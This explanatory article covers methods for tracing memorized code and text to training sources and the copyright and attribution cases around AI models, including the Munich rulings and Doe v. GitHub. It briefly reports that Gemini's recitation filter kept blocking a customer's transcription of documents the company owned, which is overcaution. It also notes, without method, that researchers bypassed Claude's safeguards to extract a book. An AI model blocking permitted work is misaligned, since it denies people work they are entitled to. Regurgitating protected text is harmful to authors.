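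### Renamed variables

Suppose that the GPL function contains these lines:

```python
for fmt in KNOWN_FORMATS:
    try:
        parsed = datetime.strptime(text, fmt)
    except ValueError:
        continue
    return parsed
```

The model might produce the same lines with two variables renamed to fit the programmer's own code:

```python
for pattern in KNOWN_FORMATS:
    try:
        result = datetime.strptime(text, pattern)
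    except ValueError:
        continue
    return result
```

Any programmer would recognise the second version as a copy. Yet the longest run the two versions share, ignoring whitespace, is only 32 characters, from the bracket after `fmt` to the word `return`. A search that requires 150 identical characters in a row will miss it. If both variables keep recurring through the rest of the function, the other lines won't contain a long enough match either.

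Fingerprints work better, because a new name changes only the pieces of text that overlap it. The 32-character run alone contains 28 unchanged five-character pieces.

Gurioli and colleagues measured the difference by taking fragments of real code, replacing some of the recurring names with random strings, and searching for the originals among 100,000 snippets. They compared OLMoTrace's method and Winnowing with their own system, HybridSourceTracker. It uses a small neural network to pick the 100 snippets most similar to the fragment, then ranks those by their fingerprints. The table shows average scores, where a search scores 100 if the correct source comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

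| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace's method | Winnowing | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace's method does best on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In longer ones, each new name breaks the match into shorter pieces that also appear in many other files. The comparison may be slightly unfair to OLMoTrace, since the other two columns come from a test that altered only about half of the fragments. But renaming more of the variables lowered the other two systems' scores by only a few points, so the difference between the tests can't explain the 45-point gap.

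The high scores for long fragments are encouraging, but Gurioli and colleagues made the altered fragments with a simple program instead of collecting them from a model, and their collection of 100,000 snippets is tiny next to GitHub's billions of files. Winnowing slows down in proportion to the size of the collection. Their first stage avoids this, and they project that it would still take less than a second with billions of snippets.

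They did not test code in which the model had added, removed or rewritten whole statements. Such code may rework one source or blend many, so there may be no single correct source for a system to name.

### Common code and copied code

GitHub's instructions include an example of a match that means very little. To check that references are working, a programmer types `function fizzBuzz()` and accepts what Copilot suggests. FizzBuzz is a standard exercise in which a program counts upwards, printing "Fizz" for multiples of three and "Buzz" for multiples of five. Most people solve it in much the same way, so the suggestion matches public code. The log entry that mentions GPL-3.0 comes from this exercise. A programmer who took it at face value might needlessly rewrite a few lines that programmers can easily write without copying.

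Requiring longer matches would remove many of these false alarms but also miss more real copies. Selecting spans with rarer words, as OLMoTrace does, is a better approach. Liu and colleagues found that it led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest spans.

Distinctive code poses a different problem because people copy it. GitHub reported in 2023 that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A notice for the GPL function might list forty projects, some under the GPL, some with no licence, and some under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the notice stays with the code. If someone pasted the function into an MIT project and dropped the original notice, the software would report that project's licence correctly but still mislead the programmer about the function's licence. NOASSERTION is no safer,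 because code without a visible licence isn't necessarily free to use.

Commit dates can help identify the source, since the earliest copy is the best candidate for the original. But the author may have published the code somewhere else first. GitHub cites research suggesting that up to 11 per cent of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and that the vast majority of those snippets have no attribution.

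### Works outside the index

Copilot's index excludes private repositories and anything that isn't on GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can lack new code and projects deleted before the last refresh. If the model learned the date function from a project on another site, Copilot will show no notice, and the programmer may wrongly conclude that the code is original. Copilot may also point to a matching file that somebody published after the model finished training, which the model can't have learned from.

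Searching the training data avoids both errors, but usually only the developer can do that. Gurioli and colleagues argue that developers should publish their training data, or at least a searchable index of it.

An index of text also doesn't record who has permission to use it. A customer reports in *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, that they used Gemini to transcribe documents their company had full rights to. The recitation filter kept stopping the output, even after the customer stated those rights in the prompt. This is only one customer's account, but any filter that checks only the text could make the same mistake.

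### Influence

Amazon describes Kiro's references as "information about the source Kiro used to generate a recommendation". Text matching can't establish which source Kiro used, since the model may have learned the same words from a different file.

Influence-based attribution estimates how a model's output would have changed if the developer had left a particular example out of the training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) says this approach "seeks causal influence rather than lexical similarity".

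The two methods can give opposite answers. If the training data contained twelve identical copies of the GPL function, a text search would find all twelve. But if the developer removed one copy and trained the model again, the model would still learn the function from the other eleven, so the influence of each copy would be close to zero. A tutorial on reading dates, by contrast, might have made the model more likely to produce the function without sharing a line with it. The programmer who has to comply with the GPL needs the text match, while influence would matter more to someone dividing payments among the authors whose work trained the model.

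Nobody can retrain a large model once for every training example, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, known as an influence function:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Each *g* is a gradient, a list with one number per weight, showing how a small change to that weight would alter the model's error on the text. The score is high if the output and the training example would push the weights in similar directions. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the final weights, and its inverse adjusts the score for how far the weights would move. For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the error reached a minimum,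 but developers rarely train that long.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work. They trained small models on a text collection, then trained others on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. This let them confirm which sentences had taught the model that fact or pattern, and check whether influence functions found them. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. They also summarise earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest scores in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

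Repetition makes the estimates worse, and models memorize repeated text most. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in one document, an attribution method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

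Part of the problem is how the standard calculation weights tokens. It scales each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model gives a token a probability of 99 per cent, as it might throughout a memorized function, only a hundredth of the gradient remains. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The tests used invented facts, so it isn't clear how much the changes would help with long copied passages.

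Influence methods can do better than keyword search when the words don't match, as they did on *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark designed to remove the overlap in wording that keyword search depends on. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports that retraining a model without the examples its method chose damaged performance on the output more than retraining without those chosen by keyword search. But when a model regurgitates a function, the programmer and the author want to know about the overlap in wording.

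Text matching also takes much less computation. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with models far smaller than commercial ones, and still scored only a sample of about five million sentences because scoring the full collection would have taken too much computation. Checking the results by retraining is also computationally demanding. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor.

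## Is the output, or the model itself, an infringing copy?

If a search confirms that the assistant's twenty lines match the GPL function, there may be two copies at issue. One is the output on the programmer's screen, which didn't exist until the programmer asked for it. The other is in the model's weights, if what the weights hold counts as a copy. It would have existed since training, even if nobody had asked for a date function.

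Whether the model itself is a copy matters a great deal for disclosure. If only outputs can infringe, a developer's published memorization rate describes a risk, and a plaintiff still has to find an infringing output. If weights that encode memorized data are themselves a copy, publishing the rate is closer to admitting that the developer copied part of its training data into the model, which gives developers a reason not to measure memorization.

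An average rate is still weak evidence about any particular work. Edward Lee, a law professor, argues on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, that plaintiffs should have to prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output, and that the statistical likelihood that every model memorizes something is not enough. Under that rule, a developer could publish an average rate fairly safely. A log of match notices would be riskier because each entry pairs an output with a named work.

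### Infringing outputs

The question is easier to answer for outputs than for the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, a guide to memorization for lawyers, say that regurgitation is copying in the legal sense. That gives the text's author an initial case, but the company may have a good answer to it. The text may be out of copyright, under licence, or a bare list of facts, such as the names of the fifty states. Or the use may be fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission.

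Infringement also doesn't depend on a fixed number of matching tokens. American courts ask whether an ordinary observer would find the two works substantially similar. One court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not protected. A fifty-token match can therefore prove memorization without proving infringement, and a much shorter match can infringe.

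Training on a work doesn't make every later output an infringement of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites two rulings that dismissed the argument that it does, a 2024 ruling in a case against OpenAI and a May 2026 ruling in a case against Uncharted Labs, which makes the music generator Udio. (Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.) An author who finds their book in a training data summary still has to find an output that resembles it.

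AI companies often blame the user when a model's output copies its training data. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed that ChatGPT could continue the paper's articles for hundreds of words with only small changes. OpenAI called this misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* should also sue toothpick makers, because anyone who measures a toothpick finely enough and translates the digits into English can find today's lead article.

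Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in Cowen's example comes from the person doing the measuring. A ChatGPT user can likewise supply the text in the prompt. When Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of *Star Trek*, it did, and it did just as well with a parody about spices that they had just written. Neither result is useful evidence of memorization. The *Times*'s examples are different because the outputs contained article text that was not in the prompts, so that text had to come from the model.

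They also observe that AI companies defending these lawsuits tend to discuss outputs and avoid the question of how much their models have memorized. One of Anthropic's court filings uses variations on "extraction" four times and "regurgitate" once, but never "memorization".

### The Munich rulings

In November 2025, a German court ruled on the model's weights as well as its outputs. GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the songs included Helene Fischer's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries.

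*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that Munich Regional Court I found song lyrics reproduced both in the model and in its outputs. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and concluded that they were too long and complex to match by chance. According to PwC's *LG München*, it made no difference that the model held the lyrics only as probabilities. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users, whose prompts had been simple.

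EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but not the training of the model.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that GEMA also won its claims for damages and for information. In German law, a claim for information lets a rightsholder find out how extensively the infringer used the work, in order to calculate damages. This duty to disclose helps only an author who has already discovered the copying and sued.

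The court rejected one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Naming the source can itself cause harm if the model has changed the words.

The case is on appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The first court saw no need to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025).

On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from short descriptions. This case concerned six songs. They again included "Atemlos", along with "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). World IP Review's *Music rightsholders win key victory against Suno AI in Germany* also names "Daddy Cool" and "Big in Japan".

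The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which draws on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists four infringements:

- copying the songs in the United States for training
- memorizing them in the model in Germany
- communicating them to the public by offering the model
- reproducing and communicating them in the outputs

The German court had to apply American law to decide the first point, and it spent about thirty pages on fair use. It found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, and that no other exception applied. On the second point, it compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song.

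The court barred Suno from producing outputs that closely imitate the six songs, as The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports. *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

In both cases, GEMA won on claims about particular songs. It didn't need to know how much of the training data either model had memorized overall, so keeping that figure secret would not have protected either company.

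### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about outputs and its claims about training, which it could not show had taken place in the UK. One remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

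The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. She stressed that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights.

This is hard to reconcile with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, which must be in the weights of at least one version of Stable Diffusion in some form. But Getty's argument did not depend on proving that particular photographs remained in the model after training, whereas GEMA did prove that particular lyrics remained in a model. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court considered a different model and medium, and had different evidence.

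So the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. An English court might well decide differently if a claimant could make the model output one of the claimant's photographs. The courts still disagree about what counts as storage, since the Munich court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities.

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In 2026, Lemley and Cooper still cited the court's judgment as the English position.

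### One time in a thousand

Deciding whether a model contains a copy of a text is easy when the text is lyrics that the model produces in response to a simple question. It is harder when the model produces a passage only once in a thousand tries, which is the loosest threshold in the study of open-weight models and books.

Cooper and Grimmelmann would say that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", which they read to include anything from which someone can recover enough of the work. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film, and a hard drive with a lower-resolution version is a copy too.

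They don't think randomness changes this. A jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time, and otherwise just keeps the coin, still contains the record. But they do require the probability to be high enough to rule out coincidence, because a program that prints random letters has a tiny chance of printing any novel.

One in a thousand is far above that minimum, as the tests on books published after a model's training showed.

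The Act also covers methods that people later develop for recovering a work. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare models to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 AD. The scrolls were always copies, even though scholars only recently learned to read them without unrolling them. Similarly, a developer could test its model and honestly report finding nothing, and a better extraction method could later show that the model was a copy on the day of the report.

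Cooper's later article with Lemley is more cautious. Lemley and Cooper focus on the Act's requirement that a work be "fixed" in an object for more than a moment. They find the statute little help, because its definition of "fixed" covers only what the author has authorised. Read literally, the definition would mean that an infringing copy could never exist. Courts ignore the problem, so Lemley and Cooper turn to comparisons with older technology.

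Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but it doesn't contain the novel, because somebody has to type it in. The game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as the player reaches them, so a court would probably say those planets weren't in the game beforehand. A compressed music file, by contrast, is a copy even though some detail is missing, because it plays the same imperfect version of the song every time.

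They conclude that courts will probably find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It almost certainly doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, because the method that produced *Harry Potter* produced none of *Sandman Slim* beyond the prompt.

A passage that appears once in a thousand tries falls between these cases, and Lemley and Cooper argue both for and against saying that the model contains it. The model does not store the other 999 outputs in advance, because it would then have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If it generates those outputs when prompted, it seems odd to say that the thousandth was already stored.

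But the thousandth output, the memorized passage, is much more likely than any of the others. It might have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the others has a probability of one in a hundred million. A second batch of a thousand would then probably contain 999 new texts and the same passage again. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that there is probably no copy when getting the passage may take thousands of attempts.

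A rate of once in a thousand tries doesn't measure how hard a passage is to extract. If a model gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 87 per cent, random sampling produces the whole passage about once in a thousand tries. But the correct token is the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding produces the passage every time.

Now suppose the model is practically certain of 49 of the tokens but gives the other one a probability of only 0.1 per cent, because a different word is far more common there. Random sampling again produces the passage about once in a thousand tries, but greedy decoding never does. On Lemley and Cooper's test, a court would probably call the first passage a copy but might not call the second one a copy. Lemley and Cooper similarly note that deterministic methods can often recover works with an extraction probability of only 0.1 per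 cent.

The number of passages that a developer reports as passing the one-in-a-thousand threshold would therefore be a count of copies by Cooper and Grimmelmann's standard, but a count of passages that need another test by Lemley and Cooper's.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues reject this approach in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). According to Lemley and Cooper, the paper argues that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to show that a work is in the weights. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where separate software has to turn the signal into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model generates the text itself, without separate software. That seems factually right, but it doesn't show that text no user ever sees should matter under copyright law. Lemley and Cooper have some sympathy with the other side on that question.

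### If the weights are a copy

If the weights contain a copy, the developer has infringed unless it has a defence, even if no user receives the text. Copying a substantial passage from a book can be enough to infringe. Every duplicate of such a model is another copy of the work.

If the model itself is an infringing copy, developers that release their weights would be worst off, because each download makes a new copy. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to treat these developers more harshly, but think that result follows from a strict reading of the law. Outsiders can also test these models most thoroughly, so their developers would face the best evidence against them.

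Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI. Deleting only the memorized articles would be less drastic, but researchers have no reliable way to remove one work from a trained model without affecting the rest.

A developer couldn't license only the works its model had memorized, because it can't identify them all. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1 per cent of the books in Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time, and Books3 is a small part of Meta's training data. For the same reason, no developer could publish a complete list of memorized works.

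One plausible defence is that the copying is trivial. Courts sometimes excuse copying that nobody is likely to notice, such as a picture that appears briefly in the background of a film. A court could treat the copy in a model's weights the same way if users need a thousand tries to get a passage, or if an output filter stops the passage from reaching them. No court has yet extended the rule this far.

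The other defence is fair use, which Cooper and Grimmelmann consider a better way to excuse a model than denying that it contains a copy. They mention Google Books, which holds complete scans of books but shows users only small snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten. American courts found this use of the scans to be fair.

Both defences are stronger if the developer keeps memorized text from reaching users, and neither requires the developer to tell anyone that the model has memorized it.

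Lemley and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying. They would prefer a rule based on whether a model generates infringing outputs, which would ignore copies that nobody perceives. The test they predict also depends on the state of extraction research, so a new technique could turn a model that seemed lawful into an infringing copy without any change to its weights.

### American courts

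No American court has decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized. The US Copyright Office has said that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, although Lemley and Cooper note that it had no case to support this. Two California rulings in June 2025 came close to addressing the question, and in both the lack of infringing outputs helped the developer.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books in compressed form, and still held that the training was fair use. Anthropic used an output filter, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

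Under the ruling, a company benefits from blocking copies, whether or not it tells users or authors that the copies exist. The court also assumed that the filter worked, because the authors did not dispute it. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they had to bypass its safeguards.

In the tests considered in *Kadrey v. Meta*, even prompts designed to extract training data did not make Llama produce more than about fifty words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria found that this was too little to matter. Meta won mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Earlier in the case, Chhabria had dismissed the claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of the books, calling it "nonsensical".

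The fifty-word finding fits what other researchers found for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. It fits much less well for another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates, because the study of open-weight models found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Chhabria could judge only the tests that the parties had put before him, so a test that misses memorized text can help a developer in court.

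The New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are about outputs as well as training. Lemley and Cooper cite two 2025 rulings in which the court refused to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. Those rulings let the claims proceed but did not decide whether the outputs infringed. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

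### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice mainly concerns retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers in which the Gemini chatbot drew on its news articles, including one about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice about both those answers and training. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the link between training and the facts of the case "spurious at best".

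Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, largely agrees. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, says that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He considers the training questions hypothetical and inadmissible but discusses them to assist the Court, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional.

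He thinks that training on protected works involves reproducing them, and his discussion covers the trained model as well as the earlier stages. He also considers whether the text and data mining exception applies, and thinks it would not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners. His analysis is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's view that the exception does not extend to training.

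Szpunar advises the Court to treat a chatbot's use of retrieved articles as an online use of a press publication, which falls under the special right that EU law gives news publishers. The system may make technical copies of an article while retrieving it and preparing an answer. Depending on the circumstances, the publisher's right may cover those copies or the law may freely permit them. Szpunar treats separately whether the answer itself reproduces the article and makes it available to the public.

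The opinion does not bind the Court. Judgment usually follows several months later, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they may not address whether a model's weights can be a copy, leaving that question to later cases, possibly including the appeal over GEMA's lyrics.

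## Does any law require the source to be named?

The twenty lines from the GPL project came without the authors' names, the copyright notice or any mention of the licence. The American rule protecting this kind of information forbids people to remove it but does not require anyone to supply it. None of the European Union's newer rules for AI models requires a match notice. The closest thing to a duty to name the source is authors' moral right to be credited for their work, which exists in many countries and is much older than AI.

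### Section 1202(b)

Section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act dates from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which Congress passed to deal with copying in digital form. It protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes a work's title, its author's name, its copyright notice and its licence terms. Unless the copyright owner or the law allows it, nobody may:

- intentionally remove or alter CMI
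- distribute CMI, knowing that someone has removed or altered it
- distribute copies of a work, knowing that someone has removed or altered the CMI

The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will help somebody infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A programmer who accidentally deletes a file's header has not broken the rule.

An open-source author has two reasons to prefer a section 1202 claim to an ordinary infringement claim. Authors must register American works with the Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, and programmers rarely register code that they give away. Courts have generally not required registration for section 1202 claims. A winning plaintiff can also choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proving financial loss.

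### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model on which Copilot was based. In their original complaint, they said Copilot had 1.2 million users and assumed that each had received just one output that broke the rule. They counted three violations per output, for the missing attribution, copyright notice and licence terms. That would make 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion in damages at the minimum rate.

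The appeals court's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) summarises the allegations. The plaintiffs had published code in public GitHub repositories under various open-source licences. They alleged that the defendants trained Copilot on all such repositories, that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies" of its training code, and that this becomes more likely as the model grows. Their complaint included examples in which Copilot had reproduced their own code "essentially verbatim". They said that Copilot leaves out the attribution, copyright notices and licence terms when it reproduces code.

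The programmers brought several claims under state law, including negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but did not claim that the outputs infringed their copyright. Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal district court in northern California, dismissed the state claims because the Copyright Act overrides state claims that protect the same rights. According to a summary by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, he also found that only three of the five programmers could seek damages. The other two had not shown Copilot reproducing their code, so they could only ask for an order against future copying.

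The dispute then narrowed to how closely an output has to match the original. Tigar applied an "identicality" requirement, under which the work that lacks the CMI must be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). This was a serious problem for the programmers, who had alleged that Copilot modifies code more often than it copies it verbatim. If Copilot had changed `fmt` to `pattern` in the GPL function, its authors would have lost on this ground.

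Tigar let the programmers amend their complaint, and they added a study of memorization. He cited the study's statement that Copilot rarely produces memorized code in ordinary use and mostly does so when the prompt contains a long excerpt close to the training data. In June 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claim for good. That September he allowed an immediate appeal on whether section 1202(b) contains an identicality requirement.

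On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the programmers had standing to bring the case because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit. But they lost, because Copilot, as Judge Miller reasoned in the opinion, creates new works that never contained the CMI rather than removing it from an existing copy of anyone's code.

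On the court's reasoning, Copilot is like a person who memorizes the function from the GPL project and types it into a new file. That person hasn't removed any CMI, because the new file never had a header. Someone who photocopied a page of the project with the authors' names covered would have removed CMI from a copy.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported GitHub in the appeal, quotes the ruling's central passage in its *Doe v. Github* (2026). A plaintiff who alleges that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" (copyright management information) must also allege facts that show removal or alteration. CCIA accepts that, even under this ruling, a close resemblance between two works can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the CMI, and that generated code can still infringe copyright.

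So the court shifted the question from how closely the output matches to how the copy was made. This helps authors because a single renamed variable no longer defeats their claim. But it is worse for them than Tigar's rule when the copy is exact. An exact copy of the twenty lines would have passed the identicality test, but the claim now fails if the model generated the copy token by token from a prompt, unless the authors can show that someone removed the notice along the way.

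"New works" is also an odd description of regurgitated code, which is a new copy of existing text. If the weights hold a copy of the function, as the Munich court would probably say, then the output is a copy of that copy, and the notice went missing somewhere between the original file and the weights.

The programmers tried to make a similar argument on appeal. Besides their "output" theory, they had an "input" theory, that the defendants removed CMI while preparing or using the code for training. *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), their opening brief, accuses the defendants of intentionally removing CMI from the licensed code. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider the theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Another plaintiff in the western states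 could still bring such a claim.

That plaintiff would have to prove that the developer stripped the notices. A developer that trains on whole files may leave them in. The models that Barmina and colleagues tested reproduced duplicated licences, so their developers evidently had not removed every licence. If the developer leaves a notice in and the model reproduces the function without it, nobody has removed the notice at any stage.

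Two claims for breach of contract remain in the district court. One is against all the defendants for violating the open-source licences, and the other is against GitHub alone for selling licensed material. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not settle either claim, because neither was part of the appeal. They may matter more for attribution than the DMCA claim did, because the licences expressly require it. Eleven of the thirteen licences that GitHub offered in its menu for new projects required any copy or derivative to credit the owner and include a copyright notice and the licence terms.

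One day after the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the ruling against music publishers' claim about copyright management information (CMI), according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The court in the publishers' case had set a hearing for October 21.

### The case for and against a right to credit

STM, an association of academic publishers, had joined the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance in a brief urging the Ninth Circuit to reject the identicality requirement. They argued that the requirement has no basis in the wording of the statute, defeats its purpose and conflicts with copyright treaties that the United States has signed. They also noted that text is especially easy to alter. If a tiny change is enough to escape liability, the statute gives very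 little protection against software that can make such changes easily.

Losing the credit also harms open-source authors. Many of them charge nothing for their code and ask only that their names stay on it. When the names disappear, authors get no recognition and lose the easiest way to find copies, which is to search for the notice. The next programmer also can't find the project's bug fixes or check the licence.

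On the other side, EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two digital rights groups, argued that the DMCA did not create a general right of attribution and that the court should not create one either. They were concerned about people who reuse works lawfully. A critic who quotes a film, or an artist who makes a collage from magazine photographs, may have a good fair use defence against an infringement claim but still face a section 1202 claim for omitting the original notices. They might win in the end, but with damages starting at $2,500 per violation, many would settle first. The EFF's response to the ruling, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), welcomes it as a win for internet users and programmers.

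Authors Alliance (2025), a group for writers who want wide readership, agreed. It argued in its brief that someone who adapts a work has no duty to add the original's CMI to the new version, and warned of absurd results and frivolous lawsuits if the court held otherwise. CCIA and another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that if every output that resembled existing code could lead to a claim, the potential liability would suppress both the development and the use of AI.

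These arguments are good ones against a duty to credit everything a new work resembles, but much weaker against a duty to credit a long, near-verbatim copy. Nobody would call twenty identical lines with the same odd comment an adaptation, and people making fair use of such a passage rarely need to hide its source. Section 1202(b), however, sets no minimum length and doesn't mention language models, so a court that wanted the narrower duty would have had to invent it. The Ninth Circuit's reading of "remove" is more natural, and it leaves it to Congress to create the narrower duty.

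It also leaves a gap in protection for open-source authors. As Mullin's colleagues could reasonably point out, anyone whose code is copied outright can sue for infringement, but a programmer who never registered the code must register it first and usually gives up fixed damages for copying that began before registration. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes the decision as the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code.

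### Raw Story v. OpenAI

The input theory that the Ninth Circuit would not hear is the main issue in a New York case. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it removed authors' names, titles and copyright details from thousands of articles before using them to train ChatGPT.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 for lack of standing. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury as well as a broken rule, and she didn't think training on articles without their bylines was such an injury. She also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any particular article, given how much text OpenAI had used. Another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, soon reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case brought by the news site The Intercept. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he compared the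 injury to harm that courts have long recognised in copyright cases.

The publishers could not easily answer McMahon's point about outputs, because only OpenAI knows what ChatGPT has generated for its users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)* lists two questions in their appeal: whether they had standing and, if not, whether they could demand evidence from OpenAI about how it had disseminated their articles. Match notices sent to publishers would have given them some of that evidence before they sued.

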